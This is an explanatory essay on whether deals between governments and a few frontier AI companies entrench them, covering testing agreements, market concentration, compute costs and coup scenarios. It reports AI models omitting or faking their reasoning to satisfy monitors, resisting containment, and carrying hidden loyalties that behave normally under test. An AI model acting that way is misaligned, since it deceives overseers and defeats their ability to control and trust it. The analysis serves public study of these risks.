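# Concentration of power in frontier AI: whether deals between governments and a few companies entrench the leaders

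## The claim and the industry it is about

Concentration of power in frontier AI means that a small group of companies, officials or both controls the most capable AI systems, and through them gains economic, political or military power that others can no longer check. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train such models. Since 2024 the US government has settled many questions about how to test, release and buy these models by dealing directly with the developers. Some researchers and campaigners fear that these dealings, together with the cost of computing power, will entrench the current leaders, and that control of AI by an entrenched few could end in catastrophe. Others reply that competition and freely downloadable models keep power spread out, or that a world with fewer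 developers would be safer.

The fear rests on five claims, each leaning on the one before:

1. Training a frontier model has high fixed costs, mostly for compute, the computing power (specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run models. Few companies can pay, so there are few frontier developers.
2. Governments deal directly with those few. They sign bilateral deals, meaning agreements between a government body and one company, where they might have made a public rule or a pact among many companies.
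3. The deals turn into de facto standards, practices that others must follow in order to compete although no law requires them, or they give the companies that signed some other advantage.
4. The advantages entrench the leaders. Rivals find it hard to challenge them, whatever the merit of anyone's products.
5. Entrenched control of very capable AI allows a small group to commit catastrophic abuses, or leaves the public with no way to regain control.

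People who warn that these deals entrench the leading AI companies often do so without arguing that catastrophe could follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, led a letter to President Trump signed by groups ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. The signatories asked the White House to publish the framework the government uses to review frontier models before release. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture", in which regulation serves the regulated companies instead of the public, and may entrench those companies' models. Catastrophe is not part of their argument. The AI Now Institute's *The Fusing of AI Firms and the State* makes a similar complaint about exclusive procurement and land deals, which it says keep power among a few players.

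*Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes the danger that a few people with huge AI workforces could seize governments or make them irrelevant. Testing agreements play almost no part in its account. So anyone who says that government deals raise the risk of catastrophe has to combine arguments that different people made for different purposes.

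### Where the chain can break

Each step in the claim can be true while the next is false. A government that faces only five developers can still regulate them through a statute that applies to every developer, without private deals. It can sign deals that don't affect other companies, if a company that gives officials no access to its models can still sell them as easily as before. Or a deal can give a company a real advantage that disappears within a year because a rival with a better model takes its customers.

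Leaders can also entrench themselves for decades without a catastrophe, as AT&T did when it was the American telephone monopoly. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, recounts how its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the answering machine, the fibre-optic cable and the speakerphone, and how the company kept them off the market for fear that they would undermine its business. Then in 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge, and other firms built new products on them. Customers had lost out in the meantime, but the state was still able to open up the monopoly. The catastrophic conclusion follows only if AI differs from telephones in this respect, so that no later settlement could open up the leading companies.

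Corrigan, who wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a less drastic argument. He worries that the US industry could become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same blind spots, and that foreign rivals would then take the country by surprise. Someone could accept this argument, and want antitrust action because of it, while thinking AI-enabled dictatorship far-fetched.

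Power could also become catastrophically concentrated without any deals between governments and companies. This could happen if one company's systems learned to do AI research and pulled far ahead of everyone else's, a possibility that 80,000 Hours takes seriously. Refuting the claims about deals would not reduce that danger.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, reserves "catastrophic" for widespread harms that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and from which humanity can eventually recover. It calls a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, and its examples include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. By that standard, "catastrophe" in the fifth claim covers two outcomes. A terrible abuse of power that later ends would be catastrophic, while a permanent loss of public control would be existential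 even if it killed nobody.

### Who builds frontier models

As of December 2026, three US companies make the strongest publicly available models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI (more recently SpaceXAI) also train large models. The three leaders keep the weights (trained parameters) of their best models private and sell access to the models over the internet.

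An open-weight model, by contrast, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and trail the leading American models by some months. Mistral, in Paris, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at "roughly five". Much larger figures are in circulation, but they measure something else. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. It also reports that the number of developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from 2 to 8 in about three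 years. This frontier consists of the best performance on sale at each price, so a cheap model of middling ability can be on it, and a very capable one can drop off when a rival sells the same quality for less. Both OECD counts are useful for judging how much choice customers have. The argument about catastrophe concerns whoever holds the most capable systems, so the figure of roughly five is a better guide there.

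That figure comes from what outsiders can see, but the US government has seen more. In May 2026 its testing body reported completing more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that the developers had not released.

### The government's side of the table

That body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The figure of 40 comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These are bilateral deals in the sense of the second claim, because each company agrees with CAISI on testing before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that both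 have since renegotiated them.

CAISI recently changed its name. Its official page is now headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The agreements predate the change, and writing about them usually still uses the older name.

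Two more official terms come from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which the Federal Register lists as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs the head of the National Security Agency to set, through a classified process, the level of cyber capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together for early use. The order describes this arrangement as voluntary and says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The later section on the agreements considers which description fits better.

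A covered frontier model is defined by its cyber capability alone, and the threshold is secret. The ordinary term "frontier model" refers to models with the greatest general capability, and anyone can debate in public which ones those are. A model could lead the world in biology without being covered, and a small developer may be unable to tell from public documents whether its next model will be covered.

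### The layers of the industry

Models are one layer of a larger industry, and a company's power over AI may lie in another. The OECD separates five.

| Layer | What it supplies | How leading firms could shut others out, according to the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Specialised chips and the equipment for making them | Large or integrated customers get preferential access, and everyone depends on a few suppliers |
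| Cloud | Data centres that rent out compute | Providers bundle products, or use their strength in cloud services to win neighbouring markets |
| Data | Text, code, images and other material for training | Exclusive contracts keep the best data from rivals |
| Foundation models | General-purpose models that other products build on | Leaders learn cumulatively from use, and choose who may use their best models |
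| Applications | Chatbots, coding assistants and other finished products | Default settings, exclusive distribution and the trouble of switching hold customers in place |

Every layer has barriers to entry, which are costs or obstacles that incumbents, the companies already established in the market, avoid or bear more easily than new competitors. These barriers vary greatly in height. According to the OECD brief, in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, and the three largest cloud providers had 74% of the world cloud market. The brief describes the market for models as "highly oligopolistic", or dominated by a few sellers, but finds that developers typically stay on its price-performance frontier for only a few months, so a lead in models can be insecure even when the lead in the chips they depend on is very secure.

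The layers are also linked by ownership and contracts, which a count of model developers does not show. Google rents out compute, trains models and puts them into its own search engine and office software, so it can favour its own products at each step. Companies that own only one layer make contracts with companies in the others. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes how agreements between the big cloud providers and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic can affect other companies. An application that relies on one of these developers' models may become tailored to the cloud that the developer uses. Smaller cloud companies, which lack the capital for deals of that size, then lose customers they might have served just as well.

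### Measuring concentration

Economists have two standard measures of how concentrated a market is. One is the four-firm share, the combined market share of the four largest companies. The other is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, the sum of the squares of every company's share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index, calculated with market shares in per cent, runs from close to 0 for a market of very many tiny firms to 10,000 (100²) for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight.

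In a hypothetical market, five companies hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%. The four-firm share is 30 + 25 + 20 + 15 = 90%, and the HHI is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the largest company buys the second-largest, the shares become 55, 20, 15 and 10%. The four-firm share rises only to 100%, but the HHI rises to 3,025 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 3,750, because squaring the shares gives more weight to the largest company. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Nvidia's 90% share of the graphics-processor market in 2023 contributes 8,100 points by itself, so that market's HHI must have been between 8,100 and 8,200, however the other 10% was divided.

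Nobody can make the same calculation for frontier models with much confidence. The OECD notes that market share data are hard to obtain, and it is unclear what to count. Revenue, users and the volume of text processed would each give a different ranking, and a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines may never be counted as anyone's customer.

Market share measures whose products people buy, so better data on it would not settle the question of political power. Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people, and it becomes dangerous when those people cannot check it. A near-monopoly in razor blades would have a very high HHI, a standard measure of market concentration, but would not enable the company to overthrow a government. A model that its developer has finished but not released has no market share, however much it can do for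 the people inside the company. The government has no market share either, but it helps choose the trusted partners who get a powerful model first.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that safety arguments are leaving a few private firms to choose who gets to do frontier research. A firm that uses that power to refuse access loses sales, so its measured market share may fall as its control over others grows.

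A company's wealth is a better clue to its political power than its market share, since money buys lobbyists and much else, but it is an imperfect one. 80,000 Hours points out that no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's output. Courts, legislatures and elections also limit a company's ability to turn income into control of a country. The step from economic to political power depends on whether those institutions would keep working if a few people commanded most of the capable labour in the economy, which market-share indexes don't measure.

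## How control of AI by a few could become a catastrophe

Courts, legislatures and elections limit the powerful only because other people act on their decisions. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave still needs soldiers to hold the capital, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of these groups can refuse. Concentrated control of AI could end in catastrophe, the argument goes, because AI that could do these people's jobs would let a small group hold power without their cooperation.

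According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Somebody has to persuade them that the work is good, or at least tolerable. Leaders also depend on their closest allies. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, and company leaders have relied on boards and executives. A leader with capable, obedient AI systems would need these allies less.

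Stead and Hobbs divide the danger into three parts. AI has to enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they have to use it to disempower most people, and the disempowerment has to become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The group could use AI systems loyal to one leader, build hidden loyalties into models, or keep the strongest capabilities to itself.

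A government could openly buy military AI systems that developers have trained to obey the head of state, or some other official, instead of the law. If a president ordered the arrest of the legislature, a human officer could refuse, but a system trained to follow the president's instructions would carry out the order, so the president would not have to recruit any conspirators. These systems would not have to make up the whole army. As 80,000 Hours notes, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country, because the plotters persuaded the other forces not to intervene.

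To give a model a hidden loyalty, someone with access to its training would make it behave normally in tests and everyday use but serve that person's interests whenever it could do so unnoticed. Because developers use current models to help build the next ones, the model could pass its loyalty on to its successors, until a government or an army deployed one of them. 80,000 Hours says company leaders, foreign adversaries and factions within a government might try this. It says the technique may become possible as AI improves, and proposes audits of models and tighter security inside the companies as defences. The audits would be least reliable if one company's AI were far more sophisticated than anything the auditors could use to examine it.

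A group with exclusive access to the strongest AI could hack into many military systems at once, then disable them or turn them on their owners, without having to corrupt them in advance. In a more extreme version, which 80,000 Hours calls "overwhelming cognitive advantage", the group has so much more skilled AI labour than everyone else that it can outwit a whole country. It could persuade others to hand over power or quickly build a secret armed force. 80,000 Hours concedes that this version sounds like science fiction even compared with the others.

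The obvious objection is that AI companies have no armies, while a state has one and can also arrest executives or cut off the electricity to a data centre. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours itself says, and having very good AI does not automatically give anyone control of a ministry or a regiment.

This objection is very strong against a company that tried to seize a country today, but weaker against a coup that uses the state's own weapons. A president with loyal military AI, or a conspirator whose hidden loyalties have spread into the army's AI systems, would command the state's armed forces instead of fighting them. But neither can succeed until the armed forces have given AI systems enough independent control over weapons, and a government can block both by keeping people in the chain of command. 80,000 Hours expects armies to want to be careful about this,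 but worries that a war or an arms race would rush them.

Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to plant hidden loyalties in AI models, but 80,000 Hours warns that it could make a power grab by officials easier. The terms of deals between governments and companies therefore matter for the risk of a power grab, even if they have no effect on competition. If a single official can decide whom a military model obeys, a contract with an honest company could still make a coup possible.

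### Could a company overpower a state?

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) how a company might get around the state's advantage in armed force. Cotra begins by arguing that as AI gets better at finding holes in software, committing fraud, spreading propaganda and steering drones, people will need AI to protect them from it, much as the police need cars to chase criminals who have cars. Eventually every country's military would depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI.

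This dependence gives no single company much power as long as several sell equally good systems. Cotra accepts that several do now, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years and customers can switch between their chatbots fairly easily.

She argues that an intelligence explosion could end this balance. This is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, the improved AI does the next round of research faster, and capabilities rise very quickly. A company that entered the loop a few months ahead of its rivals might stay a few months ahead while its lead in capability became enormous.

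A simple formula shows why. Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles every *d* months, and that one company is *L* months ahead. Its systems are then better than its rival's by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every twelve months, a three-month lead makes the leader's AI 2^0.25, or about 1.2, times as capable as its rival's, a difference customers might hardly notice. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make it 8 times as capable, and if it doubled about every two weeks, about 64 times. These numbers are hypothetical, and there is no agreed scale for measuring capability. They only show how faster progress can widen the gap in capability even if the lead stays at three months.

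At that point, Cotra argues, human institutions and rival AI systems might both be unable to defend anyone against the leader's AI. The police and the military would have to rely on the leading company for protection from its own AI. If the company had trained its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, the AI systems working throughout the US government would in effect be double agents. Or the company could refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra sees a "good chance" of the huge lead and calls the weapons "plausible", and says both depend on how fast the explosion goes.

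The main difficulty for this argument is that rivals are only months behind. If they start intelligence explosions of their own, they will reach any given level of capability a few months after the leader does. A lead that short is dangerous only if the leader can use it to gain a permanent advantage, for example by sabotaging rivals or by building and deploying weapons. AI can design weapons quickly, but producing them also takes materials, factories and testing. The leader's intelligence explosion might also fizzle out early and let the others catch up, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

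Some of the evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from the people in charge of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He can see models that the public can't, but stricter rules might favour his company, and he mentions that critics have accused it of hype and regulatory capture. Even if his account is right, it describes how quickly the whole frontier is moving, and one company could dominate the others only if they fell behind.

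Cotra considers keeping several companies level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less room for safety work. She prefers two rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that stop even the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to check that companies complied with both rules.

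### The stronger models inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Exclusive access to the strongest AI already exists. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some results from such models are already public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

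To stage a coup, however, a company would need a private model strong enough to defeat a state, not just one better than its public models. The would-be rulers would also have to be able to direct it. Mills reports that the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. Proving a famous theorem is extraordinary, but it does not show that a model could disarm a government.

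Control over the models falls even further short of what a usurper would want. According to Mills's sources, the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers used to monitor models by reading the reasoning they wrote out before answering, but the most advanced models have sometimes omitted this reasoning or produced a misleading version that satisfies the monitors. An executive who used such a system to seize power would be trusting it not to seize power itself. 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason power might stay distributed, since ambitious people may not dare to use AI that could turn on them. But the same lack of control could also lead to a disaster that no human had planned.

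The access is also less exclusive than a coup would require. Two competing companies have such models, and the government's testing body, CAISI, has evaluated state-of-the-art models before their release. The companies also still need their staff, who can act as a check by leaking or resigning. More than two dozen people spoke to a reporter about matters their employers would presumably have liked to keep quiet. Automation would remove this check, because if AI did most of the research inside these companies, far fewer people would know enough to warn anyone.

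The gap between internal and public models could well widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, explains why the leading developers may lose interest in releasing their best work. He points out that before a public release, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, make arrangements with cloud providers, and train the model in skills that AI research doesn't require, such as designing slides. This slows down work on the next model. Releases that threaten people's jobs could also provoke the public or the government, while the same model would attract less attention if used only inside the company. A company that expected to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first would have little reason to sell today's models.

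Safety concerns are also a reason for companies to withhold their strongest models. Mills describes a debate at both companies, and among other researchers, about whether to reserve frontier models for internal use. Some people would like the companies to keep the strongest models and give outsiders access only through particular products for business, science or mathematics. That might prevent a stranger from using a model to build a weapon, but it would also leave a few executives with sole control of the most capable AI in the world, the situation Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is to its disadvantage.

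Patel thinks the case for internal use gets the danger backwards. If a company can't trust its monitors to catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, it has even less reason to let that model build its own successor, which might inherit flaws that nobody would notice. He proposes that the public should have access to a model for at least 90 days before any developer uses it to build the next one, and he hopes this would help prevent power from concentrating in the leading company.

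He offers this as an amendment to an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested legislation that would make developers wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop a more capable one. Anthropic itself will try a voluntary 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

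A waiting period alone, whatever its length, would slow the company's work on its next model but wouldn't give anyone else access to the current one. A rule like Patel's or Cotra's would spread access, but Patel's would let companies train their public models to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign adversaries couldn't use them to catch up. After the 90 days, the developer would still be the only one able to use the model for the research that drives an intelligence explosion.

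### The slower route through wealth and dependence

Power could also concentrate without a coup or a sudden lead. 80,000 Hours describes how a company or country might become so rich, and so necessary to everyone else, that existing institutions would keep operating but decide very little.

Control of AI by a few companies could become a catastrophe partly because it could change who pays taxes. Governments have a selfish interest in keeping citizens healthy, educated and reasonably contented, because such people work productively, pay taxes and rarely rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would lose that interest. Elections might continue, but a government that depended on a few companies for its revenue would find it very hard to refuse those companies. Elections could also come too rarely to have much influence if AI made everything else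 change faster.

In an extreme case, one actor could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose that a company starts with 1% of world output, which is more than any company earns now, and that its income grows *k* times as fast as everyone else's, in the sense that the ratio between the two is multiplied by *k* each year. That ratio begins at 1 to 99. For the company to have 99% of everything, the ratio must become 99 to 1, an increase by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. The number of years this takes is

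t = ln(9,801) / ln(k)

The company reaches that point in about 13 years if the ratio doubles every year (*k* = 2), and in about 96 years if it rises by 10% a year. Both calculations assume that nobody breaks up the company, taxes away its gains or builds a competing AI in the meantime, and 80,000 Hours accepts that such complications make the outcome less likely. Thirteen years would give a determined government plenty of time to act, so the scenario depends on the government being unwilling to act or unable to see that it should.

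The third element, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference, would make it harder for people to notice what was happening. Companies and officials could keep their most important work secret. AI advisers could favour the companies that made them, perhaps because nobody had checked how training affected the advisers. Companies could also tailor their lobbying to each member of Congress, offering money and expert AI help for re-election. 80,000 Hours says that researchers have studied this less than coups or economic growth, and that people may turn out to be hard to manipulate.

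A fictional story in the same profile combines these elements. Fearing China, the US government brings all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Three years later, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with a rival, but the council's economic models forecast a collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Nobody stages a coup. Stead and Hobbs call this kind of reliance technological dependency, which means that AI becomes essential to a society or the alternatives to it disappear.

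The story illustrates how a public body could lose control through ordinary decisions about whom to consult and what to buy, though it is not evidence that this will happen. The government can reverse such decisions as long as it has other suppliers and employs people who can judge the advice it gets. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI systems is not permanent disempowerment if people keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

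### Why concentrated power could be hard to undo

Wealth, political control and control of information can each be used to get more of the others. An enormously wealthy company can buy political influence, a group that has seized a government can direct money to itself, and people who can't find out what is going on will struggle to stop either. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks that power concentration would reinforce itself, and worries more about the combination than about any one of the three. The experts it consulted disagree about which matters most.

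Past tyrannies had weaknesses that an automated one might lack. Strikes and uprisings work because a regime needs workers and fears crowds, but they would have little effect on one with automated factories and an automated army. Dictators die, but AI systems could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. Foreign rivals have brought down many governments, but a regime that ruled the whole world would have none. AT&T had to open up its patents in 1956 because it could not defy the government. A company or ruler that controlled the means of enforcement could ignore a similar order.

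A few people who controlled AI could do immense harm. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, which killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and argues that people willing to seize power are more likely than most to misuse it. Even well-meaning rulers would have no reason to keep serving everyone else once their position was secure.

None of this follows from concentration alone, as AT&T's long monopoly shows. Even a group that did take power might rule without cruelty. 80,000 Hours grants that AI could make people rich enough to live very well under rulers they hadn't chosen, and that rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to silence or torture anyone. It finds these arguments plausible but not very persuasive, since spite and fanaticism don't depend on fear. People who hold power today, including voters and most politicians, generals and business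 leaders, would also resist losing it. They have a very good chance of succeeding if the change is slow enough for them to see it.

The argument for catastrophe depends heavily on how quickly AI advances and which jobs it takes over. If AI advances gradually and people keep the jobs that matter most for the use of force, a few dominant companies would be a serious problem, but one that governments have dealt with before. If AI takes over those jobs within a few years, while one group has much better AI than everyone else, governments' usual remedies might come too late. Nobody knows which is more likely, and the best available estimates are only opinions.

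### What 272 experts thought

The most detailed survey of such opinions is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds, and 214 completed all three.

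The experts considered 24 risks but gave probabilities only for those within their own expertise. Eighty listed expertise in "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". For each of two scenarios, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years from late 2025. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

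| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |

The experts' 18% covers a much broader risk than someone using AI to seize permanent power by 2030. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. An expert could therefore give it a high probability without expecting a coup.

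"Catastrophic" was also broad, covering financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. If a monopoly overcharged the world by slightly more than $20 billion a year for five years, an expert could reasonably have counted that as a catastrophe, even if nobody died or lost the right to vote. The political threshold is stricter. The catastrophic level requires "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", while the breakdown of democratic institutions followed by an authoritarian takeover counts only as "severe", one level lower. A coup that a country later reversed might therefore not be included in the 18%. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the examples at each level may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might rank closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

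The figures summarise the panel's beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and there are no past cases from which to calculate how often AI concentrates power. The 95% interval reflects only uncertainty about the panel's average, so the true probability could easily lie outside it. Saeri and colleagues name power centralisation among the risks on which the experts disagreed most. People who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, so a figure of 18% stands out less than it would alone.

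The fall to 11% is also hard to interpret, because Saeri and colleagues left the mitigations vague and each expert could have imagined different policies. Still, the experts expected mitigations to help less here than against racing between developers, where their estimate fell from 16.6% to 7%. One called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that the companies developing AI are also the best placed to profit from it.

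Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert, whatever their speciality, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation was chosen by 23.5%, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. This question did not use the scale of harms, so the $100 billion threshold can't have inflated the answers. But it used the same broad definition of the risk, so some who chose power centralisation may have been thinking of dictators and others of very rich companies.

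## How the cost of compute limits the number of developers

Only about five companies train frontier models, and the usual explanation is that almost nobody else can afford to. A developer has to pay for chips, electricity and failed experiments before it can sell anything. These are fixed costs, meaning they stay the same however many customers the model attracts. Running the model for customers, called inference, also costs money, but each answer costs a tiny fraction of what the training did.

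If a developer spends *F* on training and serves *q* customers at a cost of *c* each, its average cost per customer is

F/q + c

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on training and $50 a year on serving each customer. With 100 million customers, training adds $100 to the cost of each, for a total of $150. A rival with an equally good model and the same costs but only 20 million customers has to recover $500 of training cost from each, for a total of $550. The larger developer can make a good profit by charging $200, a price at which its rival would fall far short of covering its costs.

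This advantage is weaker in AI than in ordinary software because inference has a substantial cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, with revenue of $4.5 billion. Inference therefore cost 60% of revenue. At that ratio, Anthropic would have needed more than $10 billion in revenue to cover inference and its research and training compute, before paying any staff.

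Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, in the prospectus for its public share offering. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the prospectus, reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, nearly 15 times as much as a year earlier, while compute costs had only quadrupled. In early 2025 the company spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue, and by mid-2026 it spent 48 cents and made an operating profit. A large fixed cost would produce this pattern, though better models and more lucrative customers could also have helped.

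### What the frontier costs now

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Costs have grown more slowly than compute because chips have improved, but they have still risen because developers use so much more compute. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, which is close to the yearly growth in compute.

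The growth rate of training costs is uncertain. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which also uses Epoch AI's data, charts the most expensive known training runs. The record is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023, which implies that costs only about doubled each year. An older Epoch AI study of 45 models found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Poleg's chart probably understates recent costs because it includes only models whose costs outsiders can estimate. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers have since released much stronger models without disclosing enough for anyone to rank their training runs by size.

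The final training run is also a small part of what a developer pays. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Denain and Wu also found that final runs made up about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. A newcomer to the frontier that has to find out for itself what works therefore needs billions of dollars, even if its final run costs a few hundred million.

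A developer also needs compute to run its experiments. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure, under contracts that last up to 20 years. Parekh adds up the commitments partner by partner and gets about $800 billion. Even the lower figure is more than eleven times Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue.

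The companies that own the data centres are spending on a similar scale. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure, mostly buildings and equipment, in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The total covers everything the four companies build, and much of the new capacity will serve paying customers, so it does not measure the cost of entering the market for models. A developer can rent compute without owning a data centre, but the owners it rents from may be its competitors.

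### How many developers can the market support?

A standard model from economics shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Suppose that *n* identical firms sell the same product, and that each decides how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. Demand is linear, P = a − bQ, where *P* is the price and *Q* the total amount sold, and serving one more unit costs *c*. In equilibrium each firm sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units, at a price that exceeds *c* by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

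profit = M/(n + 1)², where M = (a − c)²/b

*M* stands for the size of the market, and equals four times what a monopolist would earn before fixed costs. New firms keep entering as long as this profit covers the fixed cost *F*, so entry stops near

n = √(M/F) − 1

rounded down to a whole number. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of the real AI market.

| Market size *M* | Fixed cost *F* | Firms that fit | Profit of each before fixed cost | Profit of each if one more entered |
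|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $10 billion | 5 | $11.1 billion | $8.2 billion |
| $400 billion | $40 billion | 2 | $44.4 billion | $25.0 billion |
| $1,600 billion | $40 billion | 5 | $44.4 billion | $32.7 billion |

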